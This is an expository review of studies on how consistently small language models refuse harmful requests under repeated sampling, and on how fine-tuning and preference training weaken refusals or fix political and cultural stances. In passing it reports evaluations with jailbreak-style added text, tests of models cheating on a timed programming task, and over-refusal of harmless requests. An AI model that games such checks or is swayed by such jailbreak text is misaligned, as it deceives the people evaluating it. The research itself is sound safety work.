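In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) tested four instruct models of 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, two standard collections. Each model answered every request 20 times, at four temperatures with five random seeds each (a seed is the number that starts the software's random draws). A judge model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, labelled each of the 70,080 answers as a refusal, partial help or compliance.

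Larsen's Safety Stability Index (SSI) is the share of a request's answers that have the most common label:

$$\mathrm{SSI} = \frac{\max_c n_c}{N}$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of answers with label $c$, and $N$ is the total, in this case 20. If a model refuses 16 times, helps partially three times and complies once, the index is 0.80. It is 1 when all answers get the same label and close to one third when they divide evenly. Larsen counts a request as unstable if its index is below 0.8. The index measures sampling stability, not safety, since a model that complied all 20 times would also score 1.

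The flip rate is the share of requests whose answers did not all get the same label. It depends heavily on the number of samples per request. A model that departs from its usual decision 2% of the time would have a flip rate of about 10% with five samples and 33% with twenty. In the table, the first two columns use all 20 answers to each request, and the others use the five at each temperature.

| Model | Mean SSI | Flips, all 20 | Temp. 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
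|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.965 | 18.4% | 4.9% | 9.9% | 11.3% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.944 | 27.3% | 5.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.938 | 27.7% | 12.0% | 17.6% | 18.6% | 18.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.938 | 26.3% | 9.2% | 15.4% | 20.1% | 22.8% |

Between 18% and 28% of requests flipped, but only 7–12% fell below the 0.8 threshold, so for most requests that flipped, one decision was still clearly the most common. Flips became more common as the temperature rose, except in Qwen 3, where they levelled off after 0.3. More flips did not mean more harm, since compliance was lowest (3.0%) at a temperature of 1.0, perhaps because the answers were less coherent.

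Many flips were between refusal and partial help. The average flip rate fell from 24.9% to 11.4% when Larsen counted partial help as refusal, and to 17.8% when Larsen counted it as compliance. So for about one request in nine, the same model fully complied in some samples and refused or only partly helped in others.

### Flips at temperature zero

At temperature zero, Llama gave five identical answers to only 73.4% of requests, and Qwen 2.5 to only 17.6%. Changing the seed should have no effect at that setting, because the software takes the most probable token at every step.

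Part of the reason is that a computer rounds its intermediate results, so the order in which it adds numbers affects the last digits of the sum. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that rounding alone is not enough, because the same calculation can give the same result every time. But a server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and a different batch size can change the order of the additions. According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), the resulting difference can change which token scores highest when two scores are nearly equal. Every later token then depends on the changed text.

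In an example with Qwen3-8B from *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), the server ran eight copies of a prompt together, and the answer first differed at token 58 from the one it gave when the prompt ran alone. Three other batches produced no difference. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found a good deal of variation with the 16-bit number format BF16 and almost none with 32-bit numbers.

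A flip at temperature zero can therefore reveal a near-tie, as in the random-number experiment. But the tie could be between two harmless wordings early in the answer that happen to lead to different decisions, rather than between refusing and complying.

The judge also caused some of the flips, because Larsen ran it at its default temperature of 1.0. Among requests that had received five identical answers, the judge gave mixed labels for 1 of 643 from Llama and 9 of 154 from Qwen 2.5. Larsen concludes that at least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature zero came from the judge. If the judge gave mixed labels at the same rates on all 876 requests, it would account for about 51 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips, but only one or two of Llama's 45.

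### Ambiguous requests

Larsen used keywords to sort the requests into categories of harm, and found that stability differed greatly between them:

| Category | Requests | Mean SSI | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 112 | 0.568 | 89.3% |
| Misinformation | 30 | 0.822 | 20% |
| Hacking | 118 | 0.862 | 22% |
| Self-harm | 15 | 0.990 | 0% |

The compliance rate on copyright requests was 45.9%, the highest of any category. Larsen suggests that the model doesn't clearly classify reproducing protected text as harmful. It's also possible that a small model misquotes a song and the judge has to decide whether the attempt counts as compliance. Responses to requests with plainly dangerous words such as "bomb" tended to be slightly more stable.

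The ranking is more trustworthy than the exact figures, because these percentages imply about 132 unstable requests, while Larsen's highest overall count for any one model is about 125. The categories may overlap, or the figures may combine several models. Either way, much of the instability concerns copyright, where reasonable people also disagree about what a model should do. A high flip rate on such a set of requests is weak evidence that a model would respond inconsistently when asked to help build a weapon.

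### Harmless data and noisier scores

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured how fine-tuning on harmless data affects a model's refusals. They trained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B with LoRA on Dolly and Alpaca, two general instruction-and-answer datasets, using 14,624 examples from each. Neither dataset contains questions about safety, but both cover many subjects, so this is not narrow fine-tuning in the strict sense. The team repeated each run with five seeds and saved the model after each of five passes through the data. With a further experiment on self-generated answers, this produced 150 checkpoints.

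They tested the checkpoints on the 440 unsafe requests of SORRY-Bench, which cover 44 risk categories. A classifier judged whether each answer gave substantial help, and the harmfulness score is the share of requests that received such help. The score rose substantially for both models on both datasets, then stayed high or kept rising with further passes.

When the team ran the benchmark five times on the same checkpoint at a temperature of 0.7, the scores also generally varied more after fine-tuning than before. In one sample, a fine-tuned Llama model refused a request to insult foreign students and criticised the user for asking, but in another it wrote the insults.

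Different training seeds added to the spread. In the most extreme case, five Llama models trained on Dolly for four passes scored between 0.73 and 0.82, differing only in their seed. Some of that range must come from sampling, because these tests also used a temperature of 0.7, but with 440 requests, sampling noise alone would typically spread five such scores over about 0.05 at most. The scores also varied between seeds at temperature zero, so the training seed had an effect of its own.

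Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased Llama's average score in every comparison, but the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that comparing one run at each temperature could have shown a decrease. The same change made no discernible difference for Mistral. Temperature therefore can't be the general explanation for harmful answers after fine-tuning.

GPT-4o-mini, by contrast, became less likely to comply with harmful requests after fine-tuning on the same kinds of data through OpenAI's service. Fraser and colleagues suspect that OpenAI adds safeguards of its own, which would hide the effect of the data.

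### Which models did they start from?

Fraser and colleagues describe their two open models as instruction-tuned, but their footnotes link to the pretrained versions. Mistral AI distinguishes the linked model from the Instruct version in its *Model Card for Mistral-7B-v0.3*, and NVIDIA lists Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct as two models. The team could have linked to the wrong versions, or they could have trained base models.

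Whether Fraser and colleagues started from base models matters because a base model has had no refusal training for fine-tuning to undo, and may fail to help with a harmful request only because it rambles. Mistral AI's model card includes a sample of the model's output that begins "This is another test of the new blogging software" and soon repeats itself. If Fraser and colleagues used models like this, some of the rise in harmfulness would come from learning to answer questions at all. Even the Instruct version of Mistral may have had little refusal training to undo, since it has no moderation mechanisms, according to the card.

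The main finding also holds for models that certainly had safety training. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models on harmless data, producing 138 versions. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. General instruction data such as Alpaca usually weakened refusals, while mathematics and medical questions mostly did not.

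Their results also support the finding about seeds. They always took the most probable token, which removes sampling noise, and compliance still differed between three seeds by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26. For 4 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset, a researcher would have concluded from one seed that refusals had weakened by 10 points or more and from another that they had not.

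### Training on the model's own answers

Fraser and colleagues tested whether the data or the training process had made the model more harmful. They kept the questions from Dolly and Alpaca, had Llama-3.2-1B write new answers, and trained the same model on them. Harmfulness ended only slightly above its starting level, far below the level after training on the original answers. With the Dolly questions, it even fell after the first pass through the data.

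In theory, SFT on answers sampled from the model itself should have little effect. The gradient is the gap between the model's probabilities and the target, and these targets average out to the model's own probabilities, so the average gradient is zero. Individual examples still change the model, and several passes over the same fixed answers can make it memorise them, which may be why safety eventually fell slightly. The experiment is good evidence that LoRA and compressed weights do not weaken refusals by themselves. We can't tell from it which feature of the original answers weakened refusals, because the answers' content, style and format all changed at once.

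A model that trains on its own unaltered answers also learns almost nothing new. Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024) tried a more useful version in *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They showed Llama-2-7b-chat each answer in a dataset, asked it to write its own response using that answer as a guide, and then trained it on these responses. The table gives the share of safe responses to harmful requests, first for the requests alone and then with text added to defeat the model's safeguards.

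| Training data | Plain requests | Requests with added text |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 99.8% | 88.9% |
| Alpaca, original answers | 86.5% | 52.7% |
| Alpaca, rewritten | 96.2% | 86.2% |
| Dolly, original answers | 81.7% | 26.5% |
| Dolly, rewritten | 96.4% | 72.7% |

Rewriting the answers preserved most of the model's safety, and the model still learned its task. On a test of using software tools, its accuracy rose from 19.6% to 36.6% with the rewritten answers and to 34.8% with the originals. The team detected refusals by matching keywords. This is cruder than using a judge model, but it can hardly explain gaps this large.

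Training a model on its own answers does not always prevent forgetting, however. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, had models answer questions, then trained them on only the correct answers. Performance on other tasks, including two safety tests, still fell severely. One possible reason is that discarding wrong answers moves the training target away from the model's own distribution, though this shift is also what allows the model to learn. Forgetting was much milder when the model generated new answers before each training pass, so that the data reflected its latest changes.

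Chen and colleagues conclude that training on the model's current answers is what prevents forgetting. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) dispute this in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*. They revisited the case with the worst forgetting, in which SFT on a general-knowledge test had lowered Llama-3.1-8B's scores on other tasks by an average of 38.5 points. With different training settings, ordinary SFT on another model's answers produced a larger gain on the test and essentially no loss on the other tasks. In a second experiment, a lower learning rate and smaller batches reduced the gain on the new task by 1 point and the loss on the old ones by 9 points.

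The suite of old abilities includes refusals, but the scores are averages over nine categories, so a model could lose some of its refusals while the average holds steady. Still, the result makes it hard to attribute the damage to unfamiliar answers alone. How far each training step moves the model also matters.

Self-generated safety data also depends on what the model already knows. *ThinkSafe* (2026) improves reasoning models by having them write their own refusals, and it notes that this assumes they still have safety knowledge from earlier training, which a base model may lack.

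### The variance of a yes-or-no decision

The wider spread that Fraser and colleagues found after fine-tuning sounds like a loss of stability on top of the loss of safety. It may be partly arithmetic. If a model complies with probability $p$, and one scores compliance as 1 and refusal as 0, the variance of a single decision is

$$p - p^2 = p(1-p)$$

This is zero when the model always refuses or always complies, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when $p$ is one half. So when fine-tuning moves a model from almost never complying to complying about half the time, repeated scores must become noisier.

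Suppose a model starts with a margin of 4 in favour of refusing, and fine-tuning steadily shifts that margin toward compliance. The last column gives the standard deviation of the score on a benchmark of 440 such requests:

| Margin for refusal | Complies | Two samples agree | Noise in the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.8% | 96% | 0.6 points |
| 2 | 12% | 79% | 1.5 points |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 2.4 points |
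| −2 | 88% | 79% | 1.5 points |
| −4 | 98.2% | 96% | 0.6 points |

The model's decisions are as stable in the last row as in the first, but it now complies with nearly every request. Someone who judged the training by stability alone would see a problem midway through and none at the end.

The same arithmetic partly explains why, within each model in Larsen's data, requests with higher compliance rates had lower stability (rank correlations from −0.47 to −0.70). When a yes-or-no decision has a compliance rate below one half, the index equals 1 minus that rate, so a strong negative correlation is unavoidable. Larsen's third label weakens this relationship but does not remove it.

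Real benchmarks mix requests with different probabilities, which makes the overall compliance rate a poor guide to noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes the noise from sampling different answers to the same question from the noise due to the choice of questions, and relates them by the law of total variance. For yes-or-no decisions, with $p_i$ as the probability of compliance on request $i$ and $\bar p$ as the average, the law gives

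$$\bar p(1-\bar p) = \operatorname{mean}\big[p_i(1-p_i)\big] + \operatorname{Var}(p_i)$$

Only the first term on the right makes the score vary when one reruns the same benchmark on the same model. Suppose two models each comply with half of 440 requests on average. A model that always complies with the same 220 and refuses the rest gets the same score every time, while one with an even chance of complying with each request has the noisiest possible score.

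Of Larsen's models, Gemma refused least often, in 78.5% of answers, and Qwen 3 most often, in 92.5%. Gemma also had the fewest flips and Qwen 3 the most, the opposite of what we would expect from their overall refusal rates alone. Gemma must have been more consistent about which requests it refused.

Reasoning models fall between the two extremes. In *SAFECHAIN*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) drew five answers to each of 60 harmful requests. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 gave safe answers 47.7% of the time, but all five answers were safe for only 18.3% of requests. That share would be about 2.5% if every request had the same chance of a safe answer, and 47.7% if the model never changed its decision on a request. QwQ gave safe answers 97.0% of the time, and all five were safe for 93.3% of requests.

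For Fraser and colleagues' models, the overall score sets only an upper limit on sampling noise. That limit rises only if fine-tuning brings the score closer to one half. For the limit to rise, a model that ended at 0.77 would have had to start below 0.23. If it started between those values, the limit would have fallen, and a wider spread would need another explanation, such as the model becoming less consistent about which requests it refuses.

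### Telling a shift from a loss of stability

Repeatedly scoring a model on harmful requests cannot show which explanation is right. Suppose a model has a margin of 4 for refusing a harmful request and a margin of 4 for answering a harmless one. Fine-tuning could move both margins 3 units toward answering, or it could shrink both to a quarter of their size. In either case, the model would comply with the harmful request 27% of the time, with the same variance. The results would differ only on the harmless request, which the model would refuse less than once in a thousand samples after the shift but 27% of the time after the shrinkage.

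The data needed would therefore be many samples per request, taken at one fixed temperature before and after fine-tuning, for both harmful and harmless requests. A researcher could estimate the margin for each request and check whether fine-tuning moved the margins in one direction or pulled them toward zero. Repeating the training with several seeds would show whether the pattern was an accident of one run, and judging some of the same answers twice would show how much of the variation came from the judge. Fraser and colleagues' five repeated runs provide part of this data, but they use SORRY-Bench, which has no harmless requests.

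Measurements inside the network offer a partial substitute. Cao and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a model's activations, to separate harmful requests from harmless ones in each original chat model. They then applied the same probes, unchanged, to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the user's request, the probes worked as well as before in all 138 versions, including some that complied with most harmful requests. At the last token before the answer, the separation between harmful and harmless requests fell to a median of 38% of its original size in versions whose refusals had weakened, compared with 87% in the others.

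Harmful requests had drifted toward the harmless side, while harmless ones stayed where they were. That looks more like a shift in the harmful requests than margins shrinking in both directions. There was also some general blurring, since a probe for request length, which is unrelated to harm, lost accuracy at that last token too. The drift was largest for the requests that the model went on to answer.

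A probe can show that the activations contain information, but not that the model uses it. On requests from unfamiliar sources, the probes at the end of the request were weaker from the start and kept a median of only 84% of their separation where refusals had weakened. Because Cao and colleagues took one answer per request at temperature zero, their data cannot show whether the model's decision changes from sample to sample on the requests that drifted furthest.

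## Training models to take a side on contested questions

Fine-tuning usually weakens refusals as a side effect of teaching something else. Other researchers have studied stances directly, in some cases by training a model toward one side of a contested question. Bhatia and colleagues tracked stances on political and moral topics through SFT and preference training. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained models on one side of everyday cultural choices and then tested their steerability, the ability to adopt a stated perspective when told to. Repeated sampling can't measure steerability, because a model may give the same answer every time and still argue the other side well on request.

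### How quickly SFT sets a stance

Bhatia and colleagues treat a value as something hidden that shows in the stances a model takes. They started from 8,100 prompts that people in 75 countries wrote for PRISM, turned them into questions, dropped the purely factual ones and kept 50 on each of 11 topics, or 550 in all. The stance distribution for topic $T$ averages GPT-4o's probabilities for the three stances over five answers to each question, sampled at a temperature of 0.7, or 250 answers in all:

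$$v_s(T) = \frac{1}{250}\sum_{x}\sum_{i=1}^{5} p(s \mid x, y_{x,i}, T)$$

Here $s$ is one of the three stances and $y_{x,i}$ is the $i$-th answer to question $x$. Two of the researchers checked 100 of GPT-4o's classifications by hand and agreed with 92% of them.

Drift magnitude is the change in $v_s(T)$ between the start and the end of a training phase. The values for the three stances always sum to 1, so their drifts sum to zero. Drift time is the share of the phase that passes before a stance comes within the 95% confidence interval of the highest or lowest level it reaches. If the support stance levels off at step 90 of 1,000, its drift time is 0.09.

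The team took four base models, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen3, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned all the weights on one of two general datasets. WildChat consists of real conversations between users and ChatGPT, and Alpaca of synthetic instructions with answers. Neither is meant to teach opinions. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model drifted as follows:

| Topic | Neutral, WildChat | Neutral, Alpaca | Support, WildChat | Support, Alpaca | Oppose, WildChat | Oppose, Alpaca |
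|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | +0.38 | +0.01 | −0.12 | +0.15 | −0.26 | −0.15 |
| Abortion | +0.73 | +0.10 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.43 | −0.25 |
| Economic and social policy | +0.66 | +0.14 | −0.38 | +0.03 | −0.28 | −0.17 |
| Death penalty | +0.48 | +0.04 | −0.17 | −0.07 | −0.31 | +0.04 |
| Climate action | +0.25 | 0.00 | −0.03 | +0.10 | −0.21 | −0.10 |

Training on WildChat made this model more neutral on all 11 topics, while training on Alpaca mostly moved it toward support. Both shifts match the stances in the training data. Bhatia and colleagues searched each dataset for examples that resembled their questions and classified the stances of those examples too. In WildChat, 72.3% were neutral, and in Alpaca, 67% were supportive.

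Of 500 neutral WildChat examples examined more closely, 62% were refusals of some kind and 38% were balanced discussions. The answers come from GPT-3.5, which often declined to take a side. So the fine-tuned model probably learned a habit that OpenAI had trained into GPT-3.5, and its "neutral" score counts both balanced discussions and refusals. The stance distribution alone doesn't show which of the two increased.

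The stances changed early in training. Nearly all the drift times for WildChat are 0.09, which appears to be the first saved checkpoint, so the stances may have settled even sooner. But that checkpoint came after 500 steps of 128 examples each, or 64,000 conversations, which is early only relative to a long training run. These results don't show that a few hundred examples would be enough to change the stances.

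### Preference pairs that differ in style but not in stance

Bhatia and colleagues then trained the models on preferences from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, two widely used datasets of paired answers, and compared PPO, DPO and SimPO. SimPO scores an answer by its average log-probability per token and trains the model to score the preferred answer above the rejected one by a fixed margin. It uses no reference model, so it has no KL penalty.

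They describe the resulting drift as minimal to none. That is fair for PPO on abortion, where support rose by 0.05. It fits less well for SimPO on climate action, where training on UltraFeedback raised support by 0.27 and lowered neutrality by 0.24, about as much as WildChat had raised it. Most of the changes were still much smaller than those from SFT on WildChat.

They attribute this to how little the pairs contain about values. In most pairs in both datasets, the preferred and rejected answers took nearly the same stance and differed in length, tone or style. Preference training raises the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one, so if both support immigration, the model learns which supportive answer to write.

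To test this, they had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write a pair of answers to each of 9,453 prompts on the 11 topics, one for a given position and one against it. In one version of the dataset, the supportive answer is always labelled as preferred, and in the other, the opposing answer is. The table shows how much the stance favoured by the labels gained in the Llama model first trained on WildChat. The averages come from the per-topic results.

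| Topic | PPO, support | PPO, oppose | DPO, support | DPO, oppose | SimPO, support | SimPO, oppose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 0.00 | +0.08 | +0.53 | +0.46 | +0.15 | +0.02 |
| Abortion | −0.01 | +0.01 | +0.84 | +0.90 | +0.43 | 0.00 |
| Death penalty | 0.00 | +0.14 | +0.30 | +0.81 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Climate action | +0.05 | +0.04 | +0.44 | +0.57 | +0.24 | +0.02 |
| Average of all 11 | 0.00 | +0.05 | +0.42 | +0.49 | +0.17 | +0.01 |

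When the data contained a real contrast, DPO shifted the model's stance substantially, SimPO shifted it modestly and only toward support, and PPO hardly shifted it.

Bhatia and colleagues add that DPO amplifies a stance that SFT already favoured, but moves a model only part of the way toward a stance that SFT didn't favour. Their figures support this for Qwen3-4B, which gained 0.44 toward support on average and only 0.23 toward opposition, but not for this Llama model, which moved slightly further toward opposition. Abortion is the clearest exception. Neutrality on that topic later fell by 0.86, so the model must have been at least 86% neutral after SFT on WildChat, which means SFT had favoured neither side. DPO then took it to at least 84% support with one set of labels and at least 90% opposition with the other.

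The proposed mechanism is doubtful too. Bhatia and colleagues argue that DPO's training signal is strongest when the reference model already finds the preferred answer likely. But the DPO loss depends on how far training has shifted the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one. At the first step that shift is zero for every pair, so all pairs start with the same weight, however likely the reference model finds the preferred answer.

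The abortion result shows that a concentrated stance distribution doesn't guarantee a stable position. Before DPO, the model was neutral on abortion, and its stance distribution was nearly as concentrated as it could be. Training on fewer than 10,000 preference pairs, spread over 11 topics, was enough to move it to either side.

### Is it the algorithm?

The contrast between the three algorithms is less certain than it appears in the table. The team used a learning rate of 0.00001 for DPO and 0.0000005, a twentieth of that, for the other two, with the same batch size and number of passes. These choices followed published recommendations for each method, but part of DPO's larger effect may come from its higher learning rate.

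PPO sometimes had an effect too. In a model first trained on Alpaca, PPO with the reversed labels raised opposition by 0.36 on average, compared with 0.27 for DPO. PPO's increase on economic policy was 0.54. (The paper lists identical drifts for the Alpaca-trained Llama and Qwen models, apparently a copying error, so the result is secure for only one of them.) Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's stability to the KL penalty, yet the penalty had the same weight, 0.05, in these runs. The difference may be because PPO learns only from answers the model itself writes. A model that nearly always declines to take a side rarely produces an opinionated answer for PPO to reward, whereas DPO trains on pairs of answers written in advance.

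For PPO, Bhatia and colleagues report the usual pattern, in which a larger weight on the KL penalty holds the model closer to where it started. For DPO, they write that a smaller weight does so, which contradicts the objective DPO is derived from. The DPO loss multiplies the shift in log-odds by this weight before applying the function $\sigma$. For $\sigma$ to reach 0.95, the log-odds must shift by about 29 at a weight of 0.1 and by about 59 at 0.05, so the loss favors a larger shift when the weight is smaller. Dierking and colleagues varied the same weight in their DPO runs, and steerability fell further when it was small, as the standard account predicts.

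### Gemini and Olmo

Results from much larger models also support the finding that SFT accounts for most of the change. *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* (2026), by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, compared versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been through pretraining and SFT with the production models, which had also been through later stages such as reinforcement learning. The tests covered decisions in alignment dilemmas, unsafe answers to harmful requests, refusals of harmless requests that look harmful, and cheating on a programming task in which the model had to optimise an algorithm timed by a script it could not edit. The team also ran both versions on 50,000 anonymised user prompts. The scores were very similar throughout, which surprised the team.

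The team warns against extending this finding to other model families or future Gemini models. The two versions have similar averages but may still behave differently on individual prompts. SFT data can also carry the effects of another model's preference training, as WildChat did with GPT-3.5's refusals. If earlier, fully trained models wrote some of Gemini's SFT examples, those models' reinforcement learning would still have shaped the result.

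Olmo 3 is a partial counterexample. Sun, Conmy and Engels found in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* that safety-related values in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct became stronger during SFT and weaker again during DPO. Their test, described in a longer account of the work, *Where do LLM values come from*, has 43,960 questions that each pit two of 265 values against each other without naming them. The researchers rank the values by how often each wins. The ranking changed little during reinforcement learning, perhaps because Olmo's tasks at that stage had checkable answers and no preference judgments.

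These results can both be right. The paired answers in a preference dataset can express the same views on political topics such as immigration and still differ strongly in how readily they comply with risky requests. The Olmo experiments suggest that this happens. Training on only the less safety-minded half of a preference dataset moved the model's values further in that direction than training on all of it, because the opposing examples in the full dataset had partly cancelled each other out.

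### Training toward one side

Dierking and colleagues eliminated that cancellation. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, which GPT-4 wrote and students checked. Each question offers two actions that reflect opposite ends, or poles, of one of social psychologist Geert Hofstede's six cultural dimensions. One dimension runs from collectivism to individualism, and another from accepting uncertainty to avoiding it. A typical question asks whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. Neither answer is wrong, so a model that can no longer give one of them has lost a legitimate answer.

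They trained a separate copy of each model toward each pole of each dimension, for 12 runs per model and method. Each run used only 219 to 254 training questions, shown with their options in both orders, so this is narrow fine-tuning in the strict sense. They used SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama-3.1. They held back for testing a third of the questions in five subject areas and all the questions about work and family.

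The main tests are multiple-choice. In the default test, the prompt gives no perspective, and the score is the share of questions on which the model gives the trained pole's option the higher probability. Dierking and colleagues say a model shows default collapse when its ordinary answers concentrate on one perspective. In the steering test, the prompt describes one pole as a principle that the model must follow without exception. A question counts as steerable only if the model follows each pole when told to. All scores are averages over the two orders of the options.

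The default score doesn't measure sampling stability. A model that gave the trained option a probability of 0.51 on every question would score 100%, though nearly half its samples would be the other option.

SFT produced default collapse in all three models within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. In Llama-3.1, the default score rose from 50% to 100%, and steerability fell from 88% to 0.9%. The starting score is exactly 50% because it averages two opposite runs for each dimension. On questions about work and family, which the training data did not cover, the final models still chose the trained pole 99% of the time and were steerable on about 1%, so they had evidently not just memorised answers to particular questions.

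The effects are milder when the models answer in their own words. Dierking and colleagues removed the answer options and had another model, GPT-5.6-Luna, rate each answer from 1 to 7, where 4 is balanced. The table shows results for Llama-3.1 over the course of SFT. Each update uses one question in one order. A score of 7 means full agreement with the trained pole in the second-to-last column and with the requested pole in the last column.

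| Updates | Steerable, multiple choice | Own words, no perspective given | Own words, told to take the opposing side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 4.00 | 6.28 |
| 48 | 27% | 5.54 | 5.94 |
| 1,314 | 0.7% | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| End | 0.9% | 6.09 | 5.12 |

The new default carried over to free-form answers almost immediately, although the training included no answers of that kind. After 48 updates, the default stance in these answers had moved half the distance from balanced to the end of the scale. Steerability held up much better. Even at update 1,314, when the model picked the trained option on nearly every multiple-choice question regardless of instructions, its free-form answers still leaned toward the opposing side on request. GPT-4.1 mini kept most of its free-form steerability until the last two checkpoints.

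The models could still argue for the opposing view, though less wholeheartedly than before, so the multiple-choice result overstates what they lost. Taken alone, that result suggests the view had become almost inaccessible.

The multiple-choice scores also have a technical weakness, because the models trained on the full text of the options but the tests compare the probabilities of the letters A and B. In three of the 12 final Llama models, those letters had almost no probability left, so the test compared two very unlikely outputs. Steerability was also 0.9% or lower in the six models that still gave the letters at least 0.80 probability, so the mismatch probably doesn't explain the collapse. Each configuration was run only once, so there is no estimate of how much the results depend on the seed.

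### The KL penalty and dissenting labels

Dierking and colleagues use β for the inverse of the weight on the KL penalty. Converted to the weight itself, the RLHF results for Llama-3.1 with unanimous labels were:

| Weight on the KL penalty | Trained side leads by default | Probability left on A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 52% | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 0.13 |
| 0.05 | 69% | 0.20 |
| 0.02 | 90% | 0.41 |
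| 0.01 | 91% | 0.36 |
| 0.001 | 92% | 0.41 |

The jump between KL weights of 0.1 and 0.02 is roughly what the KL-regularised optimum predicts. The reward models typically separated the two options by 0.08 to 0.50. A reward gap of 0.3 adds 1.5 to the margin at a weight of 0.2, which may not overcome the model's original leaning, but adds 15 at a weight of 0.02. At the three largest weights, the models tended to stay on the side they had favoured before training. The low figures in the last column are a reason not to read much into differences of a few points.

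The team also simulated disagreement among annotators by reversing the labels on a random share of the training questions. With a quarter of the labels reversed, the default score at the smallest weight was 93%, as high as with unanimous labels. With 45% reversed, it was still 70%. Most of the disagreement was lost before the reinforcement learning stage, because the reward model learned the majority's general pattern and applied it even to questions whose labels had been reversed.

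DPO on GPT-4.1 mini gives the best evidence that a model can develop a firm default without losing steerability, the ability to take the other side when told to. The model's default answers collapsed almost completely to one side at every weight tested. Steerability stayed above 80% at a weight of 2 but fell below 25% at 0.05.

More training pressure doesn't always mean less steerability, though. In the free-form RLHF results, steerability fell with longer training, but models with larger KL weights ended up less steerable, even though a larger weight means weaker pressure. The final score was 4.31 at a weight of 0.1 and 5.38 at 0.001. Dierking and colleagues report this result, which fits poorly with their general conclusion that stronger pressure reduces steerability more.

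### Cannot or will not

A model that fails to argue the opposing side might be unable to tell which answer that side calls for, or it might be able to tell but not comply. Dierking and colleagues wrote a recognition test to separate these cases. The prompt describes one pole, shows the question with its two options, and asks which option matches the description, adding that this is not about the model's own preference. The model passes a question only if it answers correctly for both poles. Failing both recognition and steering suggests that the model cannot identify the answer, while failing only steering suggests that it can identify the answer but will not give it.

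In Llama-3.1, recognition fell from 76% to 11% during SFT, and steerability fell with it. On most of the questions where steering failed, the model also failed the recognition test, and only a small share fitted the "will not" pattern. Dierking and colleagues conclude that loss of steerability mostly coincides with a failure to recognise the matching answer.

A simpler explanation is that the model picks the trained side out of habit. Training taught it to choose one kind of option, and the recognition test uses the same kind of options. A model that always picks the trained side will be right about one pole and wrong about the other, and it needs both to pass a question. Random guessing would pass about a quarter of the questions, so a score of 11% suggests habit more than missing knowledge. The free answers also fit this explanation, since a model that did not know what the opposing side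 recommends could hardly have leaned toward it when asked.

Recognition isn't strictly necessary for steering, either. Before any training, Llama-3.1 was steerable on 88% of questions and passed the recognition test on 76%, so it followed both principles on at least 12% without passing the test.

The link looks even weaker in a second dataset. The team repeated the SFT experiment with political questions from Pew surveys on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans mostly disagree. The untrained model took the liberal side on 82% of them. Training toward one group or the other brought the average default score to 93% and lowered steerability from 46% to 31%, but recognition rose from 13% to 33%. The drop in steerability was therefore not caused by a loss of recognition, as this test measures it.

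To repair the collapsed Llama models, Dierking and colleagues trained them only on recognition questions for both poles, with no instructions to adopt either one. On CDEval, recognition returned to 94% and steerability to 95%, while the default stayed on the trained side for 90% of questions. Free-form steerability rose to 6.63 out of 7, above the untrained model's 6.28. The Pew models' steerability on the political questions also rose, to 66%, with the default still on the trained side for 90% of questions.

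The researchers note that the recognition and steering prompts are worded alike, so skill at one may transfer to the other. Recognition training also shows the model that either option can be right, which would break a habit of always picking the same side. Either way, the speed of the recovery suggests that SFT had suppressed the opposing perspective without erasing it. Results varied across dimensions. One model trained toward short-term thinking kept its default on only 35% of questions, and another gave valid free-form answers only 21% of the time.

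The default score alone hardly distinguishes the model before the repair from the model after it, so it is limited evidence of how deeply a model has learned a value. The trained side nearly always led by default in both cases. But before the repair the model picked that side under every instruction, and afterwards it could set the preference aside on request.

### Specifying the mix of stances in advance

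Recognition training restores access to the other side but leaves the one-sided default in place. Dierking and colleagues also propose a way to control the default itself, called stance-distribution matching. The developer writes down a target $q$, the proportions in which the model's answers should express each perspective, and training penalises departures from it. With $\beta$ as the weight on the KL penalty, as in the earlier formulas, and $\kappa$ as the weight on the new penalty, the objective for one prompt is

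$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \kappa\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)$$

where $p$ is the model's actual distribution over perspectives.

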